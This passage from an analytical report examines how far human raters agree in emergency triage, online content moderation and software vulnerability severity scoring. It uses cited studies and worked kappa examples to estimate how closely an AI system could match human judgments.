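These averages are similar, but the individual coefficients that Ebrahimi and colleagues collected range from 0.21 to 0.93. This spread probably makes the very narrow interval in the first row misleading. When Ebrahimi and colleagues assumed that every study measured the same underlying agreement, their own interval was just as narrow, at 0.671 to 0.683. It became about twelve times wider when they dropped that assumption.

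The scales are also hard to rank. Ebrahimi and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.25 for the Australasian scale, 0.57 for the Canadian, 0.76 for the Manchester and 0.81 for the Emergency Severity Index. But the 0.25 comes from a single study in which 167 nurses rated nine written cases. *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a weighted kappa of 0.731 for the Australasian scale when 12 nurses in a Chinese hospital used it on 254 adult patients in person. Differences in the cases and the nurses could explain a gap of that size even if the scales were equally reliable.

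In *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (2011), Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues reviewed the research up to March 2009 and found ten usable studies of agreement. They graded nine as low quality and one as medium, mainly because it was unclear whether the patients and nurses were typical. They judged the evidence on agreement to be limited for one scale and insufficient or missing for the rest.

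### How weighting raises kappa

Some of the spread comes from the choice of statistic. Suppose two nurses sort 100 patients into three levels of urgency.

| | B: high | B: middle | B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| A: middle | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| A: low | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree on 60 of the 100 patients and differ by one triage level on the other 40. By chance, they would agree on 34, differ by one level on 48 and differ by two levels on 18. Unweighted kappa counts a one-level difference as complete disagreement, while weighted kappa counts it as partial agreement when calculating both observed and chance agreement.

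| Credit for a one-level difference | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.26 / 0.66 = 0.39 |
| One half (linear weights) | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52 |
| Three quarters (quadratic weights) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |

On a five-level scale, a one-level difference earns even more credit, with 75% of full credit under linear weights and almost 94% under quadratic weights.

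*Nurse-Physician Agreement on Triage Category* (Pourasghar, Daemi and colleagues, 2015) compared nurses' and physicians' ratings of 588 patients in a large emergency department in Tabriz, Iran. A nurse rated each patient on arrival, and a physician did so right after first seeing the patient. They chose the same level for 278 patients, differed by one level on 279 and differed by two on 31. Kappa was 0.172 unweighted, 0.312 with linear weights and 0.482 with quadratic weights. By the thresholds in the paper's methods, these values indicate poor, moderate and good agreement, respectively.

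A published kappa can also be mislabelled. *Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System* (Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh, 2020) reports a weighted kappa of 0.75 for 262 patients in Malaysia, but its table of counts gives 0.75 without weights, 0.82 with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights. A developer who compared an AI system's quadratic kappa of 0.80 with the published 0.75 would conclude that the system agreed with the staff more than they agreed with each other. It would actually have agreed with them less, because the staff's own quadratic kappa was 0.89.

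### Written cases and live patients

The Saudi study that found a simple kappa of 0.632 and a weighted kappa of 0.770 used written summaries of 160 visits drawn at random from the previous three months of hospital records. Each summary gave the patient's complaint, mode of arrival, vital signs, pain score and general appearance. Five senior and five junior nurses rated every case on the Canadian scale, which has five levels, each with a target time for seeing a doctor.

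If the 0.770 compares individual senior nurses with individual junior nurses, the reasoning behind the square-root rule gives a ceiling of about 0.88. That is the weighted kappa a system could reach with any one nurse if it had learned only the nurses' shared judgment. The agreement between nurses would then understate the ceiling by about 0.1.

*Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* also gives an "intra-rater" kappa of 0.871. Ten nurses and 160 cases produced 1,600 ratings, so no nurse rated a case twice. The figure therefore can't measure nurses' agreement with themselves, although the term suggests that and the figure was presented that way earlier. It may describe agreement within the senior group and within the junior group.

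Written cases give every rater the same information. With live patients, one nurse may ask a question that another doesn't, and a patient's condition can change between two assessments. On the other hand, both nurses can see the patient's color and hear the breathing. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the studies disagree:

- In the children's meta-analysis, the pooled weighted kappa was 0.740 for written cases and 0.709 for live patients.
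- Pishbin and colleagues found higher agreement between physicians and nurses on live patients than on written cases.
- In one American study that Ebrahimi and colleagues include, nurses agreed with each other at 0.77 on 40 written cases, while nurses and an expert agreed at only 0.57 on 498 live children. The change of raters could account for some of that difference.

For an AI system that reads files, the most relevant human comparison is between a nurse who saw the patient and one who only read the notes. In Howlett and Atkinson (2012), *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage*, a trained nurse in Canada re-triaged a month of charts on two occasions. The reviewer's rating was inconsistent with the original for 14% of 2,838 patients and 16% of 3,091, and kappa was about 0.60 both times. In Lim and colleagues' study, senior paramedics rated patients from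 junior paramedics' notes. Using the first rater's notes can inflate agreement, because the second rater can't notice anything the first left out.

### Nurses and physicians

When raters at an American hospital assessed the same 100 children live, nurses agreed with each other more than with physicians (unweighted kappa 0.92 versus 0.78), as their different training might lead one to expect. The pooled results for children don't show this pattern, with a weighted kappa of 0.747 between nurses and 0.769 between nurses and physicians. But the interval for the second figure is very wide, from 0.10 to 0.97, so the comparison within one study is more informative.

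Physicians don't necessarily agree with each other more than nurses do. In *Emergency Severity index*, Mirhaghi (2015) found that on written cases for the Emergency Severity Index, kappa was 0.45 among physicians, 0.54 among nurses and 0.81 among experts. Nurses triage patients daily, while many physicians rarely do, so practice may affect agreement more than medical training does.

Training in the scale itself could matter even more. The nurses in Pourasghar and colleagues' study had attended one two-hour course in the past year, and their agreement with physicians had an unweighted kappa of 0.172. At the children's hospital in the same city, where the nurses had taken a training course before the study, the kappa was 0.82. The patients and physicians also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from training. Still, the low agreement was a local problem, and possibly a fixable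 one, so 0.172 doesn't set a general limit on what an AI system could achieve in triage.

### Which disagreements matter

A patient who gets level 4 from one nurse and level 5 from another will probably wait either way. A one-level disagreement between levels 2 and 3 is more serious. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, a nurse who assigns level 2 usually alerts the treatment staff at once instead of moving on to the next patient.

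In Tabriz, most of the serious disagreement was over the line between levels 2 and 3. Physicians put 140 of the 588 patients at level 1 or 2, and nurses had put 105 of those 140 at level 3 or 4. In 82 of the 105 cases, the nurse chose level 3 and the physician chose level 2. Quadratic weights treat each of these as nearly full agreement, the same as a difference between levels 4 and 5. If the scale is reduced to escalating (levels 1 and 2) or not escalating, raw agreement is 82% but kappa is only 0.33. The physicians weren't necessarily right, and some patients may have got worse after the nurse saw them. But a developer who wants to know whether a system escalates the right patients would learn more from these counts than from the weighted kappa of 0.482.

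Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that most disagreements probably fall between levels 2 and 4, because the most and least urgent patients are easy to recognize. This fits well with one study in the review by Farrohknia and colleagues, in which 423 Swedish nurses rated 18 written cases and agreement was 85% at level 1, 32% to 40% at levels 2 to 4, and 65% at level 5. Other results fit less well. Agreement at level 1 was 62.5% in a Canadian study of 569 live patients and 52% among the Saudi nurses, who agreed most often at level 3.

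Raters can also agree closely on critical patients while making the same mistakes. In Lim and colleagues' study, the junior and senior paramedics agreed perfectly on level 1, assigning it to the same four patients. An expert panel that knew the test results and final diagnoses assigned level 1 to those four and to three others that both groups of paramedics had missed.

### Decisions to escalate

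Some studies have asked clinicians to decide directly whether to escalate, instead of choosing a triage level. Durand, Gentile and colleagues (2011), in *Be careful with triage in emergency departments*, collected two opinions on each of 1,578 patients at 17 French hospitals. When each patient arrived, a nurse judged whether a family doctor could have handled the problem; if so, the visit counted as nonurgent. At the end of the visit, a physician who hadn't seen the nurse's answer judged the same thing, with any test results available.

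Nurses and physicians agreed on the urgency of 76% of patients, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.71 between hospitals, though some hospitals contributed only a few dozen patients. Nurses had rated as nonurgent 124 (12%) of the 1,036 patients physicians considered urgent, and had rated as urgent 255 of the 542 patients physicians considered nonurgent. The physicians knew much more by the time they rated the patients, so part of this disagreement reflects a difference in information rather than in judgment.

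Durand and colleagues stress that kappa was only 0.20 among patients who were later admitted, compared with 0.42 among those who went home. Raw agreement, however, was higher for the admitted patients, at 88% compared with 72%. This is the prevalence paradox again, because nurses and physicians both called almost all the admitted patients urgent. Durand and colleagues' practical conclusion, which doesn't depend on the low kappa, is that the disagreement might not matter if the department treats everyone anyway, but becomes dangerous if hospitals use triage to turn patients away.

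Doctors also disagree about who should go to intensive care. Scott Santinon, an intensive care doctor, summarizes several studies on his website, Critical Condition. In one, a 2004 study by McNarry and Goldhill, 146 consultants (senior specialists) considered the same elderly patient. Their estimates of the patient's chance of survival ranged from 0% to 95%, and Santinon describes their admission decisions as barely better than chance. Even consultants with similar survival estimates often made opposite decisions.

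In that last result, the consultants disagreed about both how likely the patient was to survive and what chance of survival justifies a bed in intensive care. Outcomes from many similar patients could show whose survival estimates were better, but not how low a chance is too low. If the consultants split about evenly on admission, no system could match a randomly chosen consultant on this patient much more than half the time. A single difficult case can't show how often consultants disagree in general, and the decision may be obvious for many patients.

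The other studies that Santinon describes suggest that some of the variation is stable. In one, intensive care doctors assessing patients with severe lung disease asked for different information and weighed it differently, which sounds like a pattern difference. In an observational study of real decisions to limit life support, the doctor's identity predicted the decision better than the patient's presenting complaint or other illnesses did. Some doctors may have been more willing than others to stop treatment, which would be a level difference, but the doctors may also have treated different kinds of patients.

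### Agreement and accuracy on real outcomes

Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined whether the scale identifies patients who soon die or enter intensive care, rather than whether raters agree. They combined 27 studies with 510,777 patients. Most of the studies counted only levels 1 and 2 of the five-level scale as a warning of these outcomes.

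| Outcome | Share of these patients with a warning | Share of other patients without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a short time | 81.8% | 70.5% |
| Admission to intensive care | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients end up in intensive care. At these rates, triage would flag 41 of them and miss 9, and it would also flag 174 patients who never needed intensive care. If two nurses applied the scale identically, their kappa would be 1, but they would both miss the same 9 patients, and so would an AI system that copied either nurse perfectly.

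Results again varied widely between studies, with the share of deaths preceded by a warning ranging from 46% to 100%. Most studies covered only one hospital, and Wandl and colleagues judged that 12 of the 27 had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

Nurses look much less accurate when tested on written cases. Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, gave standard cases to 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, but only 59.2% of the ratings matched the official answers, almost the same share as in the Swiss study by Jordi and colleagues. For the most urgent cases, the share was 44.1%. The outcome studies measured a different kind of accuracy. A nurse who gives level 2 to a level 1 patient is wrong by the official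 answers but has still given a warning by the definition that most of those studies used.

The outcomes aren't a perfect standard either. Wandl and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted standard for urgency, and that researchers use death and intensive care as substitutes. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need a lifesaving injection at once and go home the same day. Level 1 is correct for that patient, but in these studies it counts as a false alarm. Intensive care admission also depends partly on the judgment of the consultant on duty. If a nurse gives a frail, critically ill patient level 2, whether that rating counts as correct may depend on which consultant is working.

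## Moderation logs and rating studies of online content

Reddit communities have volunteer moderators who decide which posts and comments stay up, and some communities publish logs of these decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzes five years of logs from 24 communities, most of them political or controversial. The logs contain about 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. According to the study, moderators dispute one case in seven.

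A case is a single comment or post together with every decision about it. It counts as disputed if at least one moderator approved it and another removed it. In one example, a word-filter bot removes a comment, a human moderator restores it, and a second human removes it again. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct answer. A moderator who reverses their own decision doesn't create a dispute, so this method can't detect occasion noise.

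The one-in-seven figure is the share of log entries that belong to disputed cases (13.5%). The share of cases that are disputed must be smaller, because a disputed case has at least two entries and most other cases have one. The 578,251 disputed entries can cover at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the log, or 8%.

### Bots and keyword filters

Many of the disputes are between a person and a keyword filter. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, whereas humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. One bot matched the string "tren" to enforce a ban on transgender topics, and removed a comment containing "entrenched". A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting a bad filter rather than disagreeing with a colleague about what the community should allow.

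It is unclear how many of the disputes are between people. By one of the study's counts, 54% of the disputed log entries come from cases that involved only humans. By another, 87% of disputed cases began with a bot and ended with a human, and fewer than 8% began and ended with a human. Both counts can be right only if disputes among humans averaged at least 27 log entries each, which seems unlikely. Disputes among humans make up about 7% of the log by the first count and about 1% by the second.

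Moderators gave a usable reason for only 594,000 of the comments. Among these, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when users of one community together disrupt another) also made up a larger share of the disputed cases. Violations of formatting rules, such as title length limits, were more common among the undisputed ones. This makes sense because moderators have to guess a writer's intent to identify trolling, whereas they can check a title's length by counting characters.

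When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference in experience, and senior moderators may overrule others because of their rank. The log doesn't show whose decision was better.

### Why a dispute rate isn't an agreement rate

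Measuring inter-rater agreement requires two people to judge the same case independently, which rarely happens in a moderation queue. The log has 4.3 million entries for 3.7 million comments, so more than four in five comments must have exactly one entry, and nobody knows what a second moderator would have decided about them. A colleague who agrees with a decision usually has no reason to act, so the log may omit the agreement. The second moderator may also know what the first one decided, so their judgments may not be independent.

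The dispute rate in a moderation log can be much lower or much higher than the rate at which moderators would disagree. Suppose two moderators would disagree on 20% of all comments, and a second moderator checks a random tenth of the decisions. The log will then show a dispute rate of 2%. If the tenth checked is instead made up of comments that users complained about, and moderators disagree on 60% of those, the rate will be 6%. A clumsy word filter could push the rate above 20% even if the human moderators agreed on everything.

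Some log entries reflect decisions about a whole conversation rather than a particular comment. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had acted on the entire conversation, for example by removing every comment in it and later restoring them.

When they wrote *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only two studies that had directly measured disagreement between moderators. In both, moderators reviewed old comments from a large Reddit discussion community. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study, with a kappa of 0.46, and on 13% of 134 comments in the other. The moderators' answers differed from what had happened to the comments on the site 26% to 28% of the time. Some comments stay up only because no moderator saw them, which may explain why this rate is higher than the rate of disagreement between moderators.

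A disagreement rate of 23% means that two moderators agree 77% of the time. The ceiling on a system's agreement with a randomly chosen moderator depends on how the disagreement is spread over the comments. If every comment were equally contentious, about 87% of moderators would favor the more popular decision on each one, so the ceiling would be 87%. If moderators were evenly split on 46% of the comments and unanimous on the rest, the ceiling would be 77%, the same as their agreement with each other. The more the disagreement is concentrated in evenly split comments, the less a system can exceed human agreement.

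### Language models on disputed comments

Alipour and colleagues also tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received a comment with the community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if approvals and removals were equally common.

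| Type of case | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The models did poorly on disputes among humans, but equally poorly on undisputed cases that involved a bot, and none scored above 0.61 on any type of case. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

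A second analysis measured how much a comment's text helps a model predict the final decision. The measure is

PVI = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision)

where the first probability comes from a model that has read the comment and the second from one that hasn't. If reading the comment raises the probability of the actual decision from 50% to 80%, PVI is log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68. A negative value means that the text pointed the wrong way. Disputes among humans had lower values than undisputed human decisions. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are inherently harder and that trying to improve the models is unpromising.

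That conclusion goes too far, because PVI measures difficulty for one model that is given only the text. In one disputed case, human moderators removed a comment that ended "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its PVI was −2.9, meaning that the model had estimated the chance of removal at about 7%. Nothing in the comment itself looks objectionable, so the reason was probably elsewhere in the conversation, and a model given the conversation might have detected it.

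The choice of reference label also limits the scores. When two moderators have made opposite decisions, the later one counts as correct. If both moderators were equally likely to act last, no system could be right more than half the time in these cases. A better reference label, such as the decision of a panel that had discussed the case, could overcome that limit.

A model may also have difficulty recognizing which cases people would dispute. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model may be most confident about some of the posts people dispute most.

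### Users, professionals and an AI system

Rating studies avoid the main problem with logs because several people judge every post. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared three kinds of moderator on ten real comments from the website of AOL, an American news portal. Each comment contained hate speech, violence, sexual content, a personal attack or someone's private information. The website's AI system had either published each comment at once or held it for approval, and a professional moderator had then made the final decision. In a later survey, 863 registered users said whether they would leave each comment up or remove it.

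| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two randomly chosen users | 60% | 0.11 |
| User and AI system | 65% | 0.19 |
| User and professional | 54% | 0.09 |
| AI system and professional | 60% | 0.20 |

Barnoy reports the second and third rows and the raw agreement in the fourth. The other figures follow from the published decisions and the share of users who would have left each comment up. By these figures, the AI system agreed with users more often than users agreed with each other. The highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen user is 67%.

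The AI system's 65% is close to that ceiling, but a system that published everything would have matched users slightly more often, because they would have left up 66% of the comments on average. The AI system held back only three of the ten comments, and a narrow majority of users would have published each of them. The AI system's kappa is a little higher than the users' own because users were much more evenly split on those three comments than on most of the others.

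The study included so few comments that one different decision by a professional would have changed the results noticeably. Each comment also had only one professional decision, so the study can't show how often professionals agree with each other.

### Experts and trained non-experts

Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *PerspectiveMod*, measured agreement among five experts with professional or research experience of moderation. The experts judged whether each of 225 comments from a civic participation website and a Reddit debating community needed a moderator to step in. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.055, barely above chance. Paid online workers, who had completed two tutorials, rated the same comments in nine batches, and their kappa ranged from −0.095 to 0.221.

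These figures are far below the 0.46 among Reddit moderators, probably because the question was much broader. Vecchi and colleagues were interested in moderation that enforces rules and also in moderation that improves a discussion, for example by keeping it on topic or drawing out other views. Three quarters of the raters would have stepped in over a comment that ended "I apologise for not being up to your standards", although it's hard to say what rule it breaks. The experts also came from different organizations and had different aims. One mainly wanted to keep discussions on topic, while others put more weight on broadening or policing them.

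Agreement between raters can depend as much on which posts they see as on the question they are asked. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 between two annotators on a broad mix of posts from the social network Bluesky. Kappa was only 0.27 when two people judged which of two AI models had decided better on posts where the models disagreed.

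Vecchi and colleagues' raters differed greatly in strictness. The experts generally wanted to step in on fewer than 30% of the comments, while some paid workers wanted to on up to 90%. After accounting for how each worker scored a comment's tone, clarity and other qualities, differences between workers explained more than half of the remaining variation in their decisions, while differences between comments explained about 1%. A system trained on the decisions of one of the strictest workers would therefore step in about three times as often as one trained on a typical expert's, but might not be any better at finding the comments that need it.

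Workers also differed in how they treated amateur moderation, in which a user points out that someone else is breaking the rules. Those who cared about fair and clear moderation tended to see this as helpful and leave the comment alone, while others were more inclined to intervene.

The study doesn't settle whether experts are more consistent than trained non-experts. There were only five experts, and unlike the workers, they saw a chart of an AI model's analysis next to each comment. The study also had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the tutorials helped.

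### Unclear rules, missing context and differing values

When moderators disagree about a post, the rules may be unclear, the moderators may lack context, or they may want different things for the community. Better rules and training should help most when the rules are unclear. Some communities could improve both a lot. Koshy and colleagues cite a new moderator whose only instructions were to "do whatever you feel makes the [community] better".

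In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 0.78 |

More detailed guidelines raised agreement, presumably because they told raters how to handle posts they would otherwise have argued about. Asking raters to apply a definition instead of their own opinion didn't help. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a smaller pilot in which breaking the decision into steps had a similar but weaker effect. One group judged directly whether comments were hate speech under Maltese law. A second group answered narrower questions, such as whether the comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 in the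 first group and 0.69 in the second.

Rules made less difference to agreement in a study of Arabic posts on Facebook. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked Arab users to send in posts that Facebook had removed, and collected 448, most about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten raters from Arab countries checked each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, then said whether they personally thought it should be removed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 for the rules and 0.37 for personal opinion.

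| | Facebook's rules | Own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against the post | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Raw agreement implied by kappa | 77% | 74% |
| Posts with a unanimous vote | 38% | 36% |
| Posts with 4 to 6 votes against | 15% | 22% |

The difference in kappa overstates the effect of the rules. If both kappas refer to the yes-or-no answers, raw agreement was only three percentage points higher under the rules. Much of the gap in kappa again reflects the prevalence paradox, because fewer raters personally wanted posts removed. The rules reduced the number of closely divided posts but hardly changed the number of unanimous ones.

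The effect may have been so much smaller than on Twitter for several reasons. The summary described most rules in a single sentence, so it was closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. The same people answered both questions, always starting with the one about the rules, and that answer may have influenced the opinion they gave next. Magdy and colleagues also excluded raters who misjudged too many obvious test posts, which could have raised agreement on both questions. Together, the two studies suggest that rules can greatly reduce disagreement, but only if they are detailed enough to settle the difficult cases.

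Rules and training can't supply missing context. A moderator may know that trolling is forbidden and still be unable to tell from one comment whether the writer is trolling. The remedy is to show the moderator the rest of the conversation or the writer's earlier comments. Barnoy cites research in which annotators labeled hate speech more consistently when they could see the conversation. In Barnoy's own survey, users saw no context, yet they gave the lack of it as a reason for only 1.5% of their decisions to leave a comment up. That figure may understate the problem, because users mostly chose from a list of ready-made reasons, and people don't always notice that information is missing. An AI system that sees only the comment has the same difficulty, and the highest agreement it can reach with moderators will be lower if they could see more than it does.

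Differences in values remain even when everyone understands the rules and has the same information. When Barnoy's users chose to leave a comment up, they said in 38% of cases that it wasn't toxic, and in 35% that it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. Users who gave the second reason might agree with a stricter moderator about what the comment means and how unpleasant it is. They disagree about how bad a comment has to be before a website should remove it. A participant interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) doubted that any system of categories could remove such differences: "No matter how toxic something is, there will still be some disagreement."

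Rules can make raters agree by getting them to set their own values aside. The Facebook raters did this in at least 12% of their judgments, where they found that a post broke the rules but didn't personally want it removed. A system trained on their judgments of whether posts broke the rules would learn to apply the rules as the raters understood them, while one trained on their personal preferences would learn to be more permissive. Higher agreement about whether posts broke the rules doesn't mean that the raters had come to share Facebook's values, or that the rules were good.

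The raters often read the rules differently than Facebook did. Facebook had removed all 448 posts, but 59% of the raters' judgments found no violation. The sample came from users who were unhappy with Facebook's decisions, so it can't show how often the company is wrong. The largest group of posts, 41%, was about Palestinian resistance groups and their leaders. The summary of the rules prohibited praise for people or groups engaged in terrorism, but didn't name any. One post asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten raters personally wanted it removed. A list of banned groups would probably have brought the raters' labels closer to Facebook's decisions. But it wouldn't have changed what the raters thought of Hamas, and someone would still have had to decide which groups belonged on the list.

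## Studies of severity and alert decisions in security and software

Security teams sort alerts and software flaws much as nurses sort patients. In a security operations center, which watches an organization's computers for attacks, detection software raises an alert when it finds something suspicious. A first-tier analyst, usually a junior one, either closes the alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. If the colleague confirms an incident, the team gives it a severity, such as medium or critical, which determines how quickly people respond. Software flaws also get a severity, which developers use to decide what to fix first.

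Mistakes at the first step are the hardest to correct. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack can continue unnoticed. Analysts can't escalate every alert because they process tens of thousands a day and almost all are harmless.

Researchers know more about how people rate flaws than about how they handle alerts, probably because descriptions of flaws are public, while companies keep their alerts confidential.

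### Scoring software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry's usual method for rating the severity of security flaws. An assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or more are critical. Different assessors are supposed to give the same flaw the same score.

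Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use the system to rate four flaws each. They concentrated on common types of flaw and on three questions that experienced assessors had described as difficult:

- **Attack vector:** can an attacker strike over any network, or only from a neighboring network, through local access or by touching the device?
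- **User interaction:** does someone other than the attacker have to do something, such as click a link?
- **Scope:** can the damage spread beyond the part of the system that the flawed component's security rules cover?

| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Official answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Chrome runs code hidden in a PDF | Network, about 70% | Network |
| Attack vector | Acrobat runs code hidden in a PDF | Local, about 60% | Local |
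| Attack vector | Banking app lets attackers pose as the bank's server | Network, about 60% | Network |
| User interaction | Website runs code hidden in a link | Required, 76% | Required |
| User interaction | Website runs code hidden in an uploaded file | Required, 58% | Required |
| Scope | The two website flaws above | Unchanged, about 60% | Changed |
| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | Unchanged, about 60% | Unchanged |

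When assessors split 60 to 40 between two answers, two chosen at random agree 52% of the time. One participant said of scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." On the two website flaws, the majority answer on scope was wrong according to the official guidance, so a system trained to match the majority would be wrong too.

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce. Like weighted kappa in triage, it gives credit for near misses. Assessors were about equally divided on the Chrome attack vector and the banking app, but the coefficient was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.746 for the banking app. The banking app's was higher because its assessors were divided between "network" and "neighboring network", which are adjacent options, while Chrome's were divided between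 "network" and "local", which are two steps apart.

Experience explained little of the disagreement. Years of using CVSS made no clear difference, but assessors who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of assessors had never read these documents. All the personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation in how many answers assessors got right.

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) reports a similar result. The researchers gave 73 people 90 minutes to score 30 flaws and compared their answers with those of the group that maintains CVSS. Security professionals were wrong in 28% of their answers about user interaction, and security students in 45%. Both groups were wrong in 35% of their answers about whether an attack would be complex. Students without security training did worse on most questions. None of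 the participants had used this version of CVSS before, so the error rates may be higher than in normal work. The average severity scores were still close to the official ones, perhaps because errors in opposite directions canceled out.

### How one answer changes the severity

The database flaw in Wunder and colleagues' study affects a Cisco product. An attacker with an administrator's password can send commands through a web page to read, change or delete data that should be off limits. The flaw's official score is 7.2 (high), but changing only the answer on scope raises it to 9.1 (critical).

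The formula adds a number for the flaw's impact to a number for how easy it is to exploit, then rounds up to one decimal place. If the scope changes, both numbers rise and the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08.

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 5.87 | 6.05 |
| Ease of exploitation | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| Sum | 7.11 | 8.33 |
| After multiplying by 1.08 | does not apply | 9.001 |
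| Final score | 7.2 (high) | 9.1 (critical) |

Most of the increase comes from the second row. The need for an administrator's password lowers the score less when damage can spread. If assessors agreed on the other seven answers and split 60 to 40 on scope, two chosen at random would give this flaw different severities almost half the time.

Other disagreements don't change the severity band. The official answers for the Chrome and Acrobat flaws differ only in the attack vector, which gives scores of 8.8 and 7.8. Both scores are in the high band, so a company that sets repair deadlines by band would give both flaws the same deadline. A developer who tests an AI system's CVSS ratings should therefore measure agreement on the band as well as on the individual answers.

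The individual answers can also be misleading as training data. One assessor thought a flaw deserved a low score and gave the attack vector as "physical" to get one. A system trained on that answer would learn the wrong attack vector, even if the low score was sensible.

### The same assessors nine months later

Nine months after the first survey, 59 of the assessors rated two of their original flaws again. Of these assessors, 68% gave a different severity to at least one flaw, but 67 of the 118 repeat ratings (57%) stayed in the same band. Of the rest, 24 moved down and 27 moved up.

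The changes went in both directions about equally, so the assessors hadn't generally become stricter or more lenient. The changes also weren't confined to a few erratic assessors. If every assessor had a 57% chance of repeating each rating, about 32% would repeat both and 68% would change at least one.

Self-agreement also gives a range for how often a model could match one assessor at best. If an assessor gives a flaw their most likely band with probability M, a model can match them at most that often. Two of the assessor's own ratings match with probability at least M², so M can't exceed the square root of their self-agreement. For these flaws, the ceiling is between 57% and 75% on average, assuming the assessors' underlying habits hadn't changed.

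The limit on agreement is probably higher for ordinary flaws. Wunder and colleagues chose two of the four flaws for the follow-up because assessors had disagreed about them more than about similar ones. The other two were cases of a missing precaution, which some assessors didn't consider a flaw. Assessors also scored the flaws alone from short descriptions, whereas in their jobs more than half always or often have a colleague review their scores.

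### Three ratings of the same Firefox flaws

Ratings that people make in their normal work also differ. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared three ratings of 2,455 security bugs in Mozilla's Firefox browser. The first usually came from the person who reported the bug, the second from Mozilla's security team, and the third from the US National Vulnerability Database.

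Reporters' initial ratings were lower than the security team's for 74% of the bugs. The two expert sources also differed, with the security team rating 44% of the bugs higher than the database did. The three sources differed partly in how high they rated bugs overall, because they define their scales differently and reporters rated most bugs as medium. But they also ranked the bugs differently, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between the initial ratings and the security team's, and 0.62 between the two expert sources. The 0.35 correlation would probably have been higher if reporters had used more of their scale.

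These differences matter because developers set a priority for 94% of the bugs before the security team had rated them. Bugs on which the first two ratings differed tended to get a lower priority.

Croft and colleagues also trained models to predict each source's ratings from written descriptions of the bugs, and scored the predictions with a correlation. A model using the original bug reports scored a poor 0.184 on the initial ratings and only 0.042 on the security team's. A model using Mozilla's public descriptions predicted the database's ratings better than Mozilla's own (0.231 against 0.160). A developer who used only one set of ratings could therefore get a very different impression of how well severity can be predicted.

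### Duplicate bug reports

Duplicate bug reports are a natural experiment on agreement between raters. Several users may run into the same bug and each file a report with their own severity label. An expert developer later marks the reports as duplicates, so the records contain several people's ratings of one bug.

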